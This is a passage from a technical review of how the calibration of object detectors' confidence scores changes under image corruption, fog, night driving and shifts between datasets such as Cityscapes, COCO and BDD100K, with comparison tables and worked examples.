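Corruption reduced accuracy far more on Cityscapes than on COCO, but it raised calibration error less. An LRP of 100 means that the detector got nothing right, so the distance from 100 roughly measures what still works. That distance fell by a third on COCO, from 42.7 to 28.5, and by more than half on Cityscapes, from 42.8 to 19.8. Calibration error, measured by LaECE0, rose by 1.9 points on COCO and 1.1 on Cityscapes. Measured by LaACE0, the Cityscapes detector was even slightly better calibrated on corrupted images than on clean ones.

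To see how this can happen, suppose a street scene holds 100 objects. On clean images a detector finds 60 of them, with 12 false alarms and an average IoU of 0.8, for an LRP of 57. On corrupted images it finds 27, with 8 false alarms and the same IoU, for an LRP of 80. These LRP values nearly match the Cityscapes results, but precision falls only from 0.83 to 0.77. Most of the LRP on corrupted images comes from the 73 missed objects, which don't enter the calibration error. The real LRP may split differently between misses and false alarms, but an engineer who tracked only LaECE0 on Cityscapes would have had little sign that the detector was failing.

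Another reason for the small rise in error on Cityscapes is that the scores were already 20 points off on clean images. Corruption could push some of them further off and bring others closer without changing the total much. Fitting a calibrator on clean images before corrupting the test images separates the effect of corruption from the error that was already there.

### What a calibrator fitted on clean images reveals

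Kuzucu and colleagues fitted two kinds of calibrator to the clean validation images, one per class, so that the corrected score would match the IoU of the box. Platt scaling uses two fitted numbers:

$$\hat p_{\text{cal}} = \sigma\bigl(a\,\sigma^{-1}(\hat p) + b\bigr)$$

The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and its inverse undoes that. The factor $a$ stretches or compresses the scores, and $b$ moves them all up or down. Isotonic regression is more flexible. It fits a curve of any shape, provided that a higher raw score never gets a lower corrected one. The table gives LaECE0, with the change in brackets:

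| Deformable DETR | COCO | COCO-C | Cityscapes | Cityscapes-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncalibrated | 12.7 | 14.6 (+1.9) | 20.3 | 21.4 (+1.1) |
| Platt scaling | 9.6 | 12.8 (+3.2) | 9.6 | 17.7 (+8.1) |
| Isotonic regression | 7.7 | 10.7 (+3.0) | 9.0 | 16.4 (+7.4) |

On Cityscapes, the calibrated scores' error nearly doubled under corruption. A calibrator turns the same raw score into the same corrected score whatever the image looks like, so the link between raw score and IoU changed, and by more than the uncalibrated detector's 1.1-point change in error suggests.

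Calibration still helped on corrupted images, but less than on clean ones. On Cityscapes-C, isotonic regression reduced calibration error by 5.0 points, from 21.4% to 16.4%, compared with 11.3 points on clean Cityscapes. On COCO, the benefit shrank less, from 5.0 points on clean images to 3.9 on corrupted ones.

Methods that build calibration into training did less well on street scenes. The TCD loss, which Munir and colleagues introduced in 2022, lowered LaECE0 on clean Cityscapes from 20.3% to 16.8%. On Cityscapes-C, however, the detector trained with it had an LaECE0 of 23.2%, higher than the plain detector's.

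On COCO, Kuzucu and colleagues compared the plain detector with five versions trained with calibration losses or similar changes. Corruption worsened the LRP of all six by 14.2 to 15.0 points and raised their LaECE0 by 0.3 to 2.2 points. LaECE0 rose least for MbLS, which had the highest value on clean images (16.5%), and most for Cal-DETR, which had the lowest (11.6%). MbLS still had the highest LaECE0 of the six on COCO-C, so the size of the rise alone is a poor guide to which detector to trust.

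### Seven detectors on Cor-COCO

The other COCO results use Cor-COCO, which has one random corruption per image, and follow the D-ECE design. Besides the 2022 supplement, three papers report uncalibrated baselines: *Cal-DETR*, *Bridging Precision and Confidence* (Munir, Khan and colleagues, 2023), and the multiclass calibration paper by Pathiraja and colleagues. *Bridging Precision and Confidence* also proposes a training loss and uses plain detectors for comparison.

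| Detector | Paper | D-ECE, clean → corrupted | AP@0.5, clean → corrupted | Share of AP kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | Munir and colleagues, 2022 | 24.0 → 23.3 | 50.5 → 27.9 | 55% |
| FCOS | Munir and colleagues, *Bridging Precision and Confidence* | 22.0 → 24.7 | 57.2 → 32.1 | 56% |
| FCOS | Pathiraja and colleagues | 15.4 → 15.9 | 54.9 → 30.0 | 55% |
| Deformable DETR | Munir and colleagues, *Cal-DETR* | 12.8 → 10.8 | 62.9 → 35.8 | 57% |
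| Deformable DETR | Pathiraja and colleagues | 7.9 → 6.8 | 62.9 → 35.5 | 56% |
| UP-DETR | Munir and colleagues, *Cal-DETR* | 25.5 → 27.5 | 57.3 → 32.5 | 57% |
| DINO | Munir and colleagues, *Cal-DETR* | 15.5 → 13.2 | 66.6 → 39.2 | 59% |

Pathiraja and colleagues use the version of D-ECE that groups boxes by position and size as well as score, so their errors can be compared with each other but not with those in the other rows. This difference in metric probably explains why their Deformable DETR looks so much better calibrated than the one in *Cal-DETR* at the same accuracy.

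Every detector in the table kept between 55% and 59% of its AP@0.5 on corrupted images, regardless of its design or its accuracy on clean images. This suggests that the papers' random draws of corruptions were about equally hard, so different draws are unlikely to explain why calibration error rose in three rows and fell in four.

The error fell by about 15% of its clean value for DINO and the two versions of Deformable DETR, and rose by 8% for UP-DETR. The three results for FCOS are hard to reconcile, since D-ECE fell by 0.7 points in the first, rose by 2.7 in the second and rose by 0.5 in the third. The first two come from papers with the same lead author and use the same measure, but their FCOS models scored an AP@0.5 of 50.5 and 57.2 on clean COCO, so the models probably differed in training.

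Changes of half a point probably mean little. In *Bridging Precision and Confidence*, Munir and colleagues trained one detector three times with different random starting weights and got D-ECEs of 8.6%, 9.0% and 9.1%. This was a small test on clean computer-generated street scenes with their own loss, so it gives only a rough idea of the noise. Pathiraja and colleagues list two FCOS baselines on clean COCO, with D-ECEs of 15.4% and 16.6%. That 1.2-point gap is more than twice the effect that corruption had on the first baseline.

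The choice of boxes affects D-ECE about as much as corruption does. Kuzucu and colleagues tested the plain Deformable DETR on clean COCO and measured a D-ECE of 12.8% when they kept all boxes scored 0.3 or higher, and 15.0% when they used the threshold with the lowest LRP. The error rose 2.2 points without any corruption. In *Cal-DETR*, corruption lowered it by 2.0 points.

Because of that sensitivity, the lower D-ECE on corrupted images is not enough to conclude that corruption improved Deformable DETR's calibration. Kuzucu and colleagues found that the calibration error of the same kind of detector rose by 1.9 points on COCO-C. They used a different measure, threshold and set of corrupted images, any of which could explain the difference. Cor-COCO also pools all its corruptions, so overconfidence on some can cancel underconfidence on others.

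Deshmukh and colleagues write in their survey that calibration "often breaks" under a shift, leaving scores too high or too low. The Cor-COCO results fit the claim that scores are too high or too low better than the claim that the shift breaks calibration, because these detectors were already poorly calibrated on clean images, with errors of 8% to 25%.

### Scores that are too high or too low

D-ECE has no sign, so these numbers don't show whether a detector became overconfident. Reliability diagrams would show this, but few published ones cover corrupted images.

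The clearest case is UP-DETR, which Kuzucu and colleagues found strongly overconfident on clean COCO. When corruption lowers an overconfident detector's precision faster than its scores, the gap between them widens, and UP-DETR's D-ECE rose from 25.5% on clean COCO to 27.5% on Cor-COCO. The two papers used different copies of the detector, one with an AP of 42.9 and the other 37.1, so these results at most suggest that overconfidence explains the rise.

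By the same reasoning, Deformable DETR and DINO may be underconfident on clean images. If their scores start out below their precision, a fall in precision narrows the gap and reduces the calibration error, as happened with both detectors. Other patterns are possible if scores fall as fast as precision or faster, so the smaller error doesn't prove that the detectors were underconfident. In *Bridging Precision and Confidence*, Munir and colleagues plot reliability diagrams for Deformable DETR on both COCO and Cor-COCO, but their discussion doesn't state whether its scores are too high or too low.

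Pathiraja and colleagues plot diagrams for several other shifts. Their FCOS detector was overconfident on Foggy Cityscapes. The only corruption in those images is simulated fog, so the finding doesn't carry over to a mixture of noise, blur and compression.

Deshmukh and colleagues note that miscalibration under shift can vary by class, object size and region of the image. A detector could be overconfident about people and underconfident about bicycles, and averaging over all 80 COCO classes could hide both errors.

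### Which corruptions hurt confidence most

The published results don't show which corruptions affect confidence most, because only one has its own printed result, the fixed-severity fog that Munir and colleagues used in 2022. The fog reduced FCOS's AP@0.5 by a quarter, while D-ECE fell from 24.0% to 22.2%. The random mixture of corruptions reduced AP@0.5 by 45%, and D-ECE was 23.3%, also lower than on clean images but by a smaller margin.

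The supplements to *Bridging Precision and Confidence* and *Cal-DETR*, both by Munir and colleagues, break the results down by type of corruption. They chart the D-ECE of Deformable DETR on COCO under each of five corruptions (defocus blur, lower contrast, pixelation, brightness and frost), without giving the numbers. The severity was fixed at 2 in the first paper and at a single unnamed level in the second. The scale of the first paper's chart runs from 10 to 14, which suggests that none of the five raised the error much above the 12.8% on clean images or lowered it by more than about three points.

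These charts leave out the corruptions that reduce accuracy most. In the earlier benchmark tests, impulse noise was among the worst and brightness among the mildest, but the five types chosen here include brightness and no noise. Severity 2 is also the second-mildest of five levels. A detector that stayed calibrated in these tests could still become miscalibrated in heavy noise.

Accuracy, at least, clearly falls as corruption becomes more severe. *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026) reports tests of four newer detectors on COCO images with a mixture of corruptions: YOLOv9, YOLOv10 and YOLOv11, which are fast one-stage models, and RT-DETR, a transformer built for speed. AP fell steadily for all four, and their curves had much the same shape. In the same study, corruptions designed as stress tests reduced accuracy more than distortions from image-quality research,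 which imitate ordinary flaws in pictures. The losses on COCO-C may therefore be larger than those from a slightly dirty lens or a cheap camera.

An evaluator could produce a ranking for confidence by computing D-ECE or LaECE0 separately for each of the 75 combinations of corruption and severity in COCO-C and reporting the signed values. This would require no new images, labels or detector runs, because measuring accuracy already requires all three.

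### Newer and open-vocabulary detectors

Open-vocabulary detectors find objects that the user names in a text prompt, whereas FCOS and Deformable DETR detect only a fixed list of classes. Developers train open-vocabulary detectors on far more varied images, but Kuzucu and colleagues found that their confidence scores were no more dependable on clean COCO. GLIP had a calibration error (LaECE0) of 13.0% and Grounding DINO 13.8%, both slightly worse than Deformable DETR's 12.7%. Both detected objects much more accurately, with LRP errors of 49.0 and 46.9 against Deformable DETR's 57.3.

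*Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) reports expected calibration error, before any recalibration, for a partly different set of detectors on ordinary Cityscapes images. Among the open-vocabulary detectors, the error was 6.3% for Grounding DINO, 5.5% for YOLOv8-World and 1.5% for OWL-ViT. Among those with fixed classes, it was 5.8% for RT-DETR, 1.9% for YOLOv8 and 8.5% for Faster R-CNN. The two ranges overlap almost completely, so whether a detector takes text prompts is a poor guide to its calibration. These errors can't be compared with the LaECE0 values because they use a different measure.

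The calibration figures for these newer detectors come from uncorrupted images and are a weak basis for predicting calibration under corruption. The transformer detectors UP-DETR and DINO both lost a little over 40% of their AP@0.5 on Cor-COCO, but the calibration error rose by 2.0 points for one and fell by 2.3 for the other.

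## What happens in fog, rain, snow and darkness?

Most calibration tests in bad weather use Foggy Cityscapes. At its thickest fog level, detectors lose between 41% and 55% of their AP@0.5, and their calibration error can rise or fall by several points. By contrast, in a 2026 test of five detectors on real photographs of bad weather, fog reduced accuracy almost not at all, while darkness reduced it by more than half. Calibration error rose for two of the detectors and stayed very low for the other three, but some of that pattern probably comes from the design of the test.

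### Simulated fog

The table gives results for uncalibrated detectors trained on clear Cityscapes images. LRP is an error, so a higher value is worse.

| Detector | Paper | Calibration error, clear → fog | Accuracy, clear → fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | Munir and colleagues, 2022 | D-ECE 15.1 → 18.4 | AP@0.5 44.9 → 20.4 |
| Faster R-CNN | Munir and colleagues, 2022 | D-ECE 16.2 → 8.4 | AP@0.5 38.3 → 22.7 |
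| Deformable DETR | Munir and colleagues, *Cal-DETR* | D-ECE 13.8 → 19.5 | AP@0.5 49.5 → 29.3 |
| Deformable DETR | Kuzucu and colleagues | LaECE0 20.3 → 18.5 | LRP 57.2 → 69.4 |

In fog, FCOS lost more than half of its accuracy, and its D-ECE rose by 3.3 points. Faster R-CNN lost 41% of its accuracy, but its D-ECE roughly halved. Both detectors were tested on the same foggy images with the same measure, so the opposite changes in D-ECE must come from the detectors or their training. The 2022 paper has no error bars, but both changes are well above the half-point of noise between training runs.

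The size of the accuracy loss doesn't predict whether calibration error rises or falls. Faster R-CNN and the Deformable DETR in *Cal-DETR* each kept 59% of their AP@0.5, but D-ECE fell by 7.8 points for Faster R-CNN and rose by 5.7 for Deformable DETR.

The two results for Deformable DETR also disagree. The model in *Cal-DETR* followed the short training schedule meant for COCO, so some of the rise in its calibration error in fog may reflect undertraining. The better-trained version from Kuzucu and colleagues became less accurate in fog, but its LaECE0 fell by 1.8 points and its LaACE0 from 26.0% to 22.3%. The two papers also use different measures and operating thresholds, and possibly different fog levels, so it is unclear how much each difference contributes to the disagreement.

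Calibrators fitted on clear images worked almost as well in simulated fog. Deformable DETR's LaECE0 rose from 9.0% to 10.0% with isotonic regression and from 9.6% to 11.3% with Platt scaling, whereas both errors nearly doubled on Cityscapes-C. A given score therefore meant nearly the same box quality in simulated fog as in clear weather. The fog was a milder shift than the corruptions, with an LRP of 69.4 against 80.2, and it left the camera, streets and labels unchanged.

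Training-time calibration was less dependable. When Munir and colleagues added their TCD loss to FCOS, D-ECE fell from 9.4% on clear images to 5.5% in fog. When Kuzucu and colleagues trained Deformable DETR with the same loss, it was better calibrated than the plain detector on clear images but worse in fog. Its LaECE0 rose from 16.8% on clear images to 24.4% in fog, where the plain detector's was 18.5%.

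Domain adaptation can also prepare a detector for fog by training it on labelled clear images and unlabelled foggy ones. The adapted detectors EPM and SSAL, both built on FCOS, reached an AP@0.5 of 38.6 and 35.0 in fog, compared with 20.4 for plain FCOS. SWDA, built on Faster R-CNN, reached 36.6, compared with 22.7 for plain Faster R-CNN.

Calibration didn't consistently improve with accuracy. In fog, plain FCOS had a D-ECE of 18.4%, compared with 15.7% for EPM and 22.1% for SSAL. SWDA had 11.2%, worse than the 8.4% of plain Faster R-CNN. SSAL trains partly on its own predictions for the foggy images. Munir and colleagues plausibly suggest that it becomes overconfident because it treats every selected prediction as a fully certain label, even if the prediction was doubtful. When they scaled those labels down according to the detector's uncertainty, SSAL's D-ECE fell to 19.5%, but its AP@0.5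 also fell slightly, to 34.2.

### Accuracy on real photographs

Mahin and colleagues compared three YOLO models, Faster R-CNN and DETR, the transformer detector that Deformable DETR improves on. They trained each model for 100 epochs on clear daytime images from BDD100K, then tested it on 3,563 other clear-weather images from BDD100K and on Swiss photographs from ACDC.

| Detector | Clear mAP@0.5 | Loss in fog | Loss in rain | Loss in snow | Loss at night |
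|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | 60.2 | 0% | 29% | 24% | 58% |
| YOLOv8m | 67.0 | 0.2% | 25% | 23% | 53% |
| YOLO11m | 68.2 | 0% | 24% | 24% | 54% |
| Faster R-CNN | 55.9 | 0% | 19% | 16% | 50% |
| DETR | 28.0 | 3% | 35% | 24% | 63% |

The large losses at night depend heavily on very few objects. The night images contain 2,000 cars, 829 people, 57 buses and 22 trucks. Buses and trucks make up less than 3% of the objects but count for half of the score, because mAP is a plain mean over the classes. YOLO11m's AP on trucks fell from 63.4 to 5.7, based on those 22 trucks.

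Averaged over cars and people only, the loss at night is between 27% and 39%, depending on the detector. That is much closer to the 28% of AP that Michaelis and colleagues' Faster R-CNN lost between day and night within BDD100K. Darkness is still the worst of the four conditions for every detector. A fair estimate for common objects is a loss of about a third, but these data aren't enough to determine how much worse buses and trucks fare.

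The thickest simulated fog removed at least 41% of AP@0.5 in the tests above, but real fog removed almost none. Faster R-CNN improved from 55.9 on clear images to about 60.0 in fog, which the table lists as a 0% loss because Mahin and colleagues count every gain as zero. Fog doesn't make objects easier to see, so something else about the foggy images must have made them easier.

One possible explanation is that the foggy scenes are less crowded. The foggy test images have fewer than 6 labelled objects each, compared with about 13 in the clear ones, and emptier scenes usually have fewer small, half-hidden cars. The study also has no clear-weather result from the same Swiss roads, so the effect of the weather can't be separated from that of the place and the camera. People were the exception in fog, with losses of 9% to 13% for all five detectors, so the fog probably did some harm that the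 mean over classes does not show.

The same doubt applies to rain, snow and night. The real losses are larger than the table shows if the Swiss scenes are easier, and smaller if the camera is harder for these detectors. ACDC includes clear-weather images of the same routes, so a researcher with bounding boxes for those images could run the missing comparison. The rain images also can't all come from the original ACDC.

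### Calibration on real photographs

Mahin and colleagues measured calibration with the D-ECE formula at an IoU threshold of 0.5, pooling all four classes. In per cent, the errors were:

| Detector | Clear | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| YOLOv8m | 2.0 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| YOLO11m | 2.1 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| Faster R-CNN | 20.2 | 24.4 | 28.4 | 23.7 | 25.6 |
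| DETR | 43.8 | 53.1 | 54.8 | 53.9 | 57.9 |

Mahin and colleagues conclude that the YOLO models give more reliable confidence in bad weather than the other two designs. This appears right, because the YOLO errors are ten to forty times smaller than those of the other two and slightly lower in every kind of bad weather than in clear weather.

I hesitate to accept that ranking, though, because the paper gives no score cut-off for the calculation, and the cut-off can determine the result.

 

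YOLO models usually return many boxes with scores near zero, almost all of them wrong. These boxes are well calibrated because their scores are about as low as their precision, so including them lowers D-ECE. Suppose a detector returns 150 boxes for an image. Fifteen have an average score of 0.6 and a precision of 0.4, a gap of 0.2. The other 135 have an average score of 0.01 and a precision of 0.01, so their gap is zero. D-ECE is then 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, or 2%. If the evaluator first discards every box scored below 0.25, the same detector has a D-ECE of 20%.

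The figure of 150 boxes per image is realistic. Taylor and colleagues ran a larger YOLO model, YOLOv8x, on 21,831 BDD100K images and kept every box scored 0.001 or higher, which gave 3.34 million boxes, or about 153 per image. If the YOLO figures in the table include boxes with scores this low, they are a poor guide to the scores a vehicle would use. The near-zero boxes would also explain why the errors shrink in bad weather, because a detector that finds fewer objects returns fewer high-scoring boxes, and the near-zero ones then carry more weight.

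Kuzucu and colleagues showed that the choice of confidence cut-off can greatly change how detectors rank, even on clean images. Of the five detectors they compared on COCO, RS R-CNN had the worst D-ECE with a cut-off of 0.3 and the best with 0.7. Recomputing the weather results with one cut-off for all five detectors, or with a cut-off chosen for each on clear images, would show whether the YOLO models' advantage is real.

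Mahin and colleagues used a single random seed, but the increases for Faster R-CNN and DETR are harder to dismiss as noise because they range from 3.5 to 14 points, much more than the half-point of noise seen elsewhere. The YOLO changes are all under one point, which is not much larger than that noise.

The paper's precision, recall and object counts also make it possible to work out roughly how many boxes Faster R-CNN returned:

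| Faster R-CNN | Correct boxes per image | False alarms per image | Precision | D-ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 10.2 | 11.5 | 0.47 | 20.2% |
| Fog | 4.4 | 7.8 | 0.36 | 24.4% |
| Night | 3.5 | 14.6 | 0.19 | 25.6% |

At night, precision fell by 27 points and D-ECE rose by 5. If the two figures cover the same boxes and the detector was overconfident throughout, its average confidence score fell from about 0.67 to 0.45, a slightly smaller drop than the one in precision.

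Faster R-CNN produced fewer false alarms per image in fog than in clear weather, but its precision still fell because the foggy scenes contained fewer real objects. Its calibration error therefore rose while its mAP improved. An emptier road could have this effect without fog, which is another reason to use a clear-weather baseline from the same place.

DETR did worse. By the same calculation, its precision fell from 0.40 in clear weather to 0.19 at night, while its D-ECE rose from 43.8% to 57.9%. Most of the nighttime error must be overconfidence, because scores can't be negative and a group of boxes with a precision of 0.19 can be underconfident by at most 0.19. If all of the error was overconfidence, the average score fell only from about 0.83 to 0.77 as the precision halved. Scores that stay high as precision falls are dangerous in sensor fusion, where an inflated camera score can override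 a correct radar reading.

DETR's poor calibration at night should not be blamed entirely on darkness, or on transformers in general. In clear weather, its mAP@0.5 was 28.0, less than half that of any YOLO model, and its confidence scores were already off by 44 points. In *Cal-DETR*, Munir and colleagues describe the original DETR as very slow to train and poor on small objects, which are common in driving datasets. A hundred epochs on 12,424 images may not have been enough. Longer training improved Deformable DETR's calibration in clear weather and might also improve DETR's in the dark.

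### A clear-day threshold after dark

These calibration errors don't include the objects that a detector misses. YOLOv8m found 76% of the cars in clear weather and 55% at night, but its D-ECE stayed under 2.1% in both conditions. The number of missed objects depends on the operating threshold, and Taylor and colleagues measured what happens when a threshold chosen on clear days is kept at night.

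They used YOLOv8x as its developers had trained it on COCO, with no further training on driving images. To choose the threshold, they used conformal risk control, a method that picks a setting from labelled images so that an error rate stays within a budget. The error here is the share of an image's real objects that have no matching box above the threshold. With $n$ labelled images, an average miss rate $\hat R(\tau)$ at threshold $\tau$ and a budget $\alpha$, the rule is

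$$\hat\tau = \max\left\{\tau : \frac{n}{n+1}\,\hat R(\tau) + \frac{1}{n+1} \le \alpha\right\}$$

The rule takes the highest threshold that meets the budget, because a higher threshold means fewer false alarms. The extra $1/(n+1)$ is a safety margin for small samples. With 128 images and a budget of 20%, the miss rate on those images must be at most 19.4%. The expected miss rate on new images then stays within 20% if they come from the same distribution as the labelled ones.

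Night breaks that condition. Taylor and colleagues report these results for a budget of 20%:

| Test images | How the threshold was set | Objects missed | False alarms per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAWN, fog | One threshold for all weather | 25.1% | – |
| DAWN, each type of weather | On the same type of weather | 18.8% to 19.4% | 1.6 to 6.2 |
| BDD100K, night | On clear days | 28% to 36% | – |
| BDD100K, night | On the same night conditions | Within budget | 43 to 117 |

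A vehicle using the clear-day threshold would miss about one object in three at night instead of one in five. Lowering the threshold brings the miss rate back down, but produces more false alarms than any planner could work with. The clear BDD100K images in the previous test contain about 13 objects each, so 117 false alarms per image would mean about nine false boxes for every real object.

So many false boxes get through because the detector misses many objects whatever the threshold. Taylor and colleagues found that 11% to 18% of objects had no matching box even at a threshold of 0.001. If at most 20% of objects may be missed, the threshold can exclude only another 2% to 9%, so it has to be low enough to let through boxes with very low scores, many of them false. A limit of 10% would be impossible to meet, since the detector already misses more than that.

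A confidence threshold set on clear days can fail at night even if the scores are perfectly calibrated. For example, a pedestrian in a dark coat may correctly receive a score of 0.2 and be missed because the threshold is 0.3, so the failure does not by itself show that the scores are miscalibrated.

Calibrated scores do allow a different way of setting the confidence threshold, based on how many false alarms a user would accept to avoid one miss. If that number is $\lambda$, the best rule is to keep each box whose probability of being real is at least $1/(1+\lambda)$. For $\lambda = 10$, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9.1%. Keeping a box with exactly that probability adds an average of 10/11 of a false alarm. Dropping it adds an average of 1/11 of a miss, which is as bad as 10/11 of a false alarm, so the two choices are equally good for the user.

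Taylor and colleagues trained a separate model on the 21,831 BDD100K training images to estimate this probability from YOLOv8x's outputs, including each box's score, size and position and how crowded the image is. Its calibration error on BDD100K's validation images was only 0.11%, though here too the many boxes with near-zero scores help lower the figure.

In the real fog of DAWN, the estimates were too low. Of the boxes near the 9.1% cutoff, 17% were real, so the rule discarded some boxes just under the cutoff that were worth keeping. Pathiraja and colleagues, however, found that their FCOS detector was overconfident in simulated fog. The two results don't contradict each other, because the tests used different detectors, datasets and score ranges, and only one used corrected probabilities. But lowering every score on the assumption that fog always makes detectors overconfident would have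 made the DAWN result worse.

Choosing a separate threshold for each type of weather kept the miss rate within its limit, but it requires the vehicle to know what the weather is, and the camera-based weather estimators that Taylor and colleagues tried couldn't distinguish fog from other conditions. Weather-specific thresholds also brought no gain when the researchers weighted misses and false alarms with $\lambda$ instead of fixing the miss rate. The weighted total was then between 0.98 and 1.03 times that of a single threshold.

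The paper is work in progress. The threshold results above come from completed runs, but the full comparison of the new method on BDD100K and DAWN and the step that would restore a guaranteed miss rate are still only planned. The DAWN figures come from only 889 usable images, 256 of them foggy. A YOLO model trained on BDD100K, which includes many images of night driving, would probably miss fewer objects after dark than one trained only on COCO, so the 28% to 36% may not be typical of a production system.

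However, the guarantee has a general weakness. *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* (2026), which applies related methods to driving images, also warns that the guarantee may fail when weather, lighting or sensors change between calibration and use. Separate thresholds for rain, snow and night only partly solve this, because drizzle and a downpour would still share one threshold, as would a lit high street and an unlit country road.

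## What happens in another city, country or dataset?

A detector trained on Cityscapes loses about as much accuracy on clear daytime images of American streets as it does in thick simulated fog. Its calibration error may rise or stay the same, and calibration error can fall when detectors move between other pairs of driving datasets. Calibrators kept most of their benefit in simulated fog but can lose all of it on photographs from another dataset.

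### From one driving dataset to another

In their 2022 paper, Munir and colleagues trained detectors on one driving dataset and tested them on another. Cityscapes shows mostly German streets, and BDD100K shows American ones. They used only the daylight images from BDD100K, so darkness plays no part in the results. For the moves from KITTI and Sim10K to Cityscapes, they counted only cars. These are the results for uncalibrated detectors:

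| Move | Detector | D-ECE, source → target | AP@0.5, source → target | Share of AP kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes to BDD100K | FCOS | 15.1 → 19.5 | 44.9 → 19.5 | 43% |
| Cityscapes to BDD100K | Faster R-CNN | 16.2 → 16.3 | 38.3 → 23.3 | 61% |
| KITTI to Cityscapes | FCOS | 15.1 → 13.0 | 94.1 → 37.4 | 40% |
| Sim10K to Cityscapes | FCOS | 16.1 → 12.2 | 79.2 → 37.6 | 47% |
| Sim10K to Cityscapes | Faster R-CNN | 23.7 → 13.9 | 66.2 → 33.9 | 51% |

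On BDD100K, FCOS's D-ECE rose by 4.4 points, while Faster R-CNN's barely changed. Individual classes can still be miscalibrated when the overall D-ECE is stable. Munir and colleagues drew reliability diagrams for each class for FCOS under two shifts and found that some of its scores were too high and others too low.

All three moves to Cityscapes lowered D-ECE, although the detectors lost about half of their accuracy or more. The lower D-ECE doesn't show that the shift itself improved calibration, because the test images differed in difficulty as well as in how closely they resembled the training data. KITTI's own test images are easy for a detector trained on KITTI, which reaches an AP@0.5 of 94.1 on them, while cars in Cityscapes are harder to find whatever the training data.

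A fairer comparison keeps the test images fixed and changes only the training data. Munir, Khan and colleagues (2021), in *Synergizing between Self-Training and Adversarial Learning for Domain Adaptive Object Detection*, made it with FCOS on Cityscapes:

| Training data | AP@0.5 on cars | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 69.7 | 0.10 |
| Sim10K | 38.0 | 0.25 |
| KITTI | 34.9 | – |

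In the 2021 figures, the detector trained on Sim10K has two and a half times the calibration error of the one trained on Cityscapes. In the 2022 table, moving from Sim10K to Cityscapes lowers the error. The 2022 table compares the same detector on its original dataset and on the new one, while the 2021 figures compare it with a detector trained on local data. Anyone deciding whether to use a detector trained elsewhere needs the 2021 comparison.

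The two papers' errors aren't directly comparable. The 2021 paper's error of 0.25, or 25%, is about twice the 12.2% in the 2022 paper, although the detectors' accuracy was almost the same (38.0 and 37.6). The description of the 2021 calculation mentions no score cut-off, so it may include different boxes. The ratio between the 2021 figures is safer to use because both come from the same calculation.

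Combining the two papers' accuracy figures gives a rough estimate of how much of the loss comes from harder test images. FCOS trained on KITTI fell from 94.1 on KITTI to 37.4 on Cityscapes. A detector trained on Cityscapes reaches only 69.7 on the same cars, so about 24 of the 57 lost points reflect the harder images and 32 reflect the training data. For Sim10K, the split is about 10 and 32 points. KITTI's photographs of real German roads were no better as training material for Cityscapes than Sim10K's images, which come from the video game Grand Theft Auto V.

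Domain adaptation recovers some of the lost accuracy, but it didn't improve calibration on Cityscapes. In the shift from Sim10K to Cityscapes, plain FCOS had an AP@0.5 of 37.6 and a calibration error (D-ECE) of 12.2%. EPM raised AP@0.5 to 46.7 and D-ECE to 16.0%, while SSAL raised them to 49.5 and 13.6%. SWDA's AP@0.5 was 7 points higher than plain Faster R-CNN's, and its D-ECE was 0.7 points higher.

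Poor calibration can also hinder adaptation. Many methods use the detector's most confident predictions on the target images as new training labels, but Munir and colleagues point out that these are often wrong after a shift. In 2021 they ran the detector ten times with random parts of the network switched off, and kept a box as a label only if its class and position were consistent across the runs. The calibration error of the selected boxes fell considerably.

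### From COCO to Open Images

Everyday photographs show the same dependence on the difficulty of the test set. In *A Review of Uncertainty Calibration in Pretrained Object Detectors*, Huseljic, Herde and colleagues (2022) took DETR and Faster R-CNN models pretrained on COCO and fine-tuned their last layers on two sets of COCO classes. One set had ten traffic classes, such as cars, people and stop signs, and the other had only giraffes and elephants. They tested the detectors on images of the same classes from Open Images, another large collection.

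Their main measure, the marginal calibration error (MCE), checks every class probability that the detector gives for a box, including the probability that the box contains only background:

$$\text{MCE} = \left(\sum_{k=1}^{K+1}\sum_{m}\frac{n_m^k}{n}\bigl(\text{acc}_k(m)-\text{prob}_k(m)\bigr)^2\right)^{1/2}$$

The index $k$ runs over the $K$ object classes and the background, and $n_m^k$ is the number of predictions whose probability for class $k$ falls in bin $m$, out of $n$ in all. The gap in each bin is between the share of predictions that truly belong to the class and the average probability. A missed object enters the calculation as a prediction that was certain of seeing background. A detector that overlooks objects therefore gets a worse MCE, whereas its D-ECE would not change. Huseljic and colleagues also computed a version with precision, which leaves out the missed objects. In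 per cent, the results were:

| Classes | Detector | mAP, COCO → Open Images | MCE | Precision version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | DETR | 48.8 → 38.1 | 5.9 → 9.9 | 4.4 → 7.3 |
| Traffic | Faster R-CNN | 47.3 → 38.7 | 8.5 → 15.0 | 6.1 → 10.8 |
| Animals | DETR | 70.1 → 71.8 | 5.3 → 4.6 | 4.6 → 4.0 |
| Animals | Faster R-CNN | 63.9 → 64.8 | 14.0 → 11.2 | 12.2 → 9.5 |

On the traffic classes, mAP fell by about a fifth and the calibration error rose by two thirds or more. The precision version of the error rose almost as steeply, so missed objects don't explain the increase. On the animal classes, both accuracy and calibration improved. Huseljic and colleagues attribute this to easier images, because the animals in Open Images were about 50% larger and there were fewer per image. A new dataset is therefore not always harder, and in both cases the calibration error rose or fell with the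 difficulty.

The measured error again depended on which boxes were counted. Faster R-CNN first produces up to 1,000 predictions per image, and post-processing then removes duplicates and boxes with low scores. Measured before that step, the MCE on the traffic classes rose only from 3.0% to 4.6% under the shift, and a simpler error that checks only the top class of each prediction fell from 6.5% to 5.6%. Most raw predictions are confidently and correctly classed as background, which dilutes the errors on the boxes that a vehicle would use.

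### A new dataset first, then corruption

Oksuz and colleagues designed a benchmark, Self-Aware Object Detection, that applies the two kinds of shift one after the other. It has a general version and a driving version, each with these stages:

1. Researchers train the detector on COCO or nuImages, and choose its operating thresholds and calibrators on the validation images of the same dataset.
2. They test it on 45,000 images from another dataset, Obj45K for COCO or BDD45K for nuImages.
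3. They test it on the corrupted copies of those images.
4. They add 110,000 images without any of the objects that the detector knows, which it should reject.

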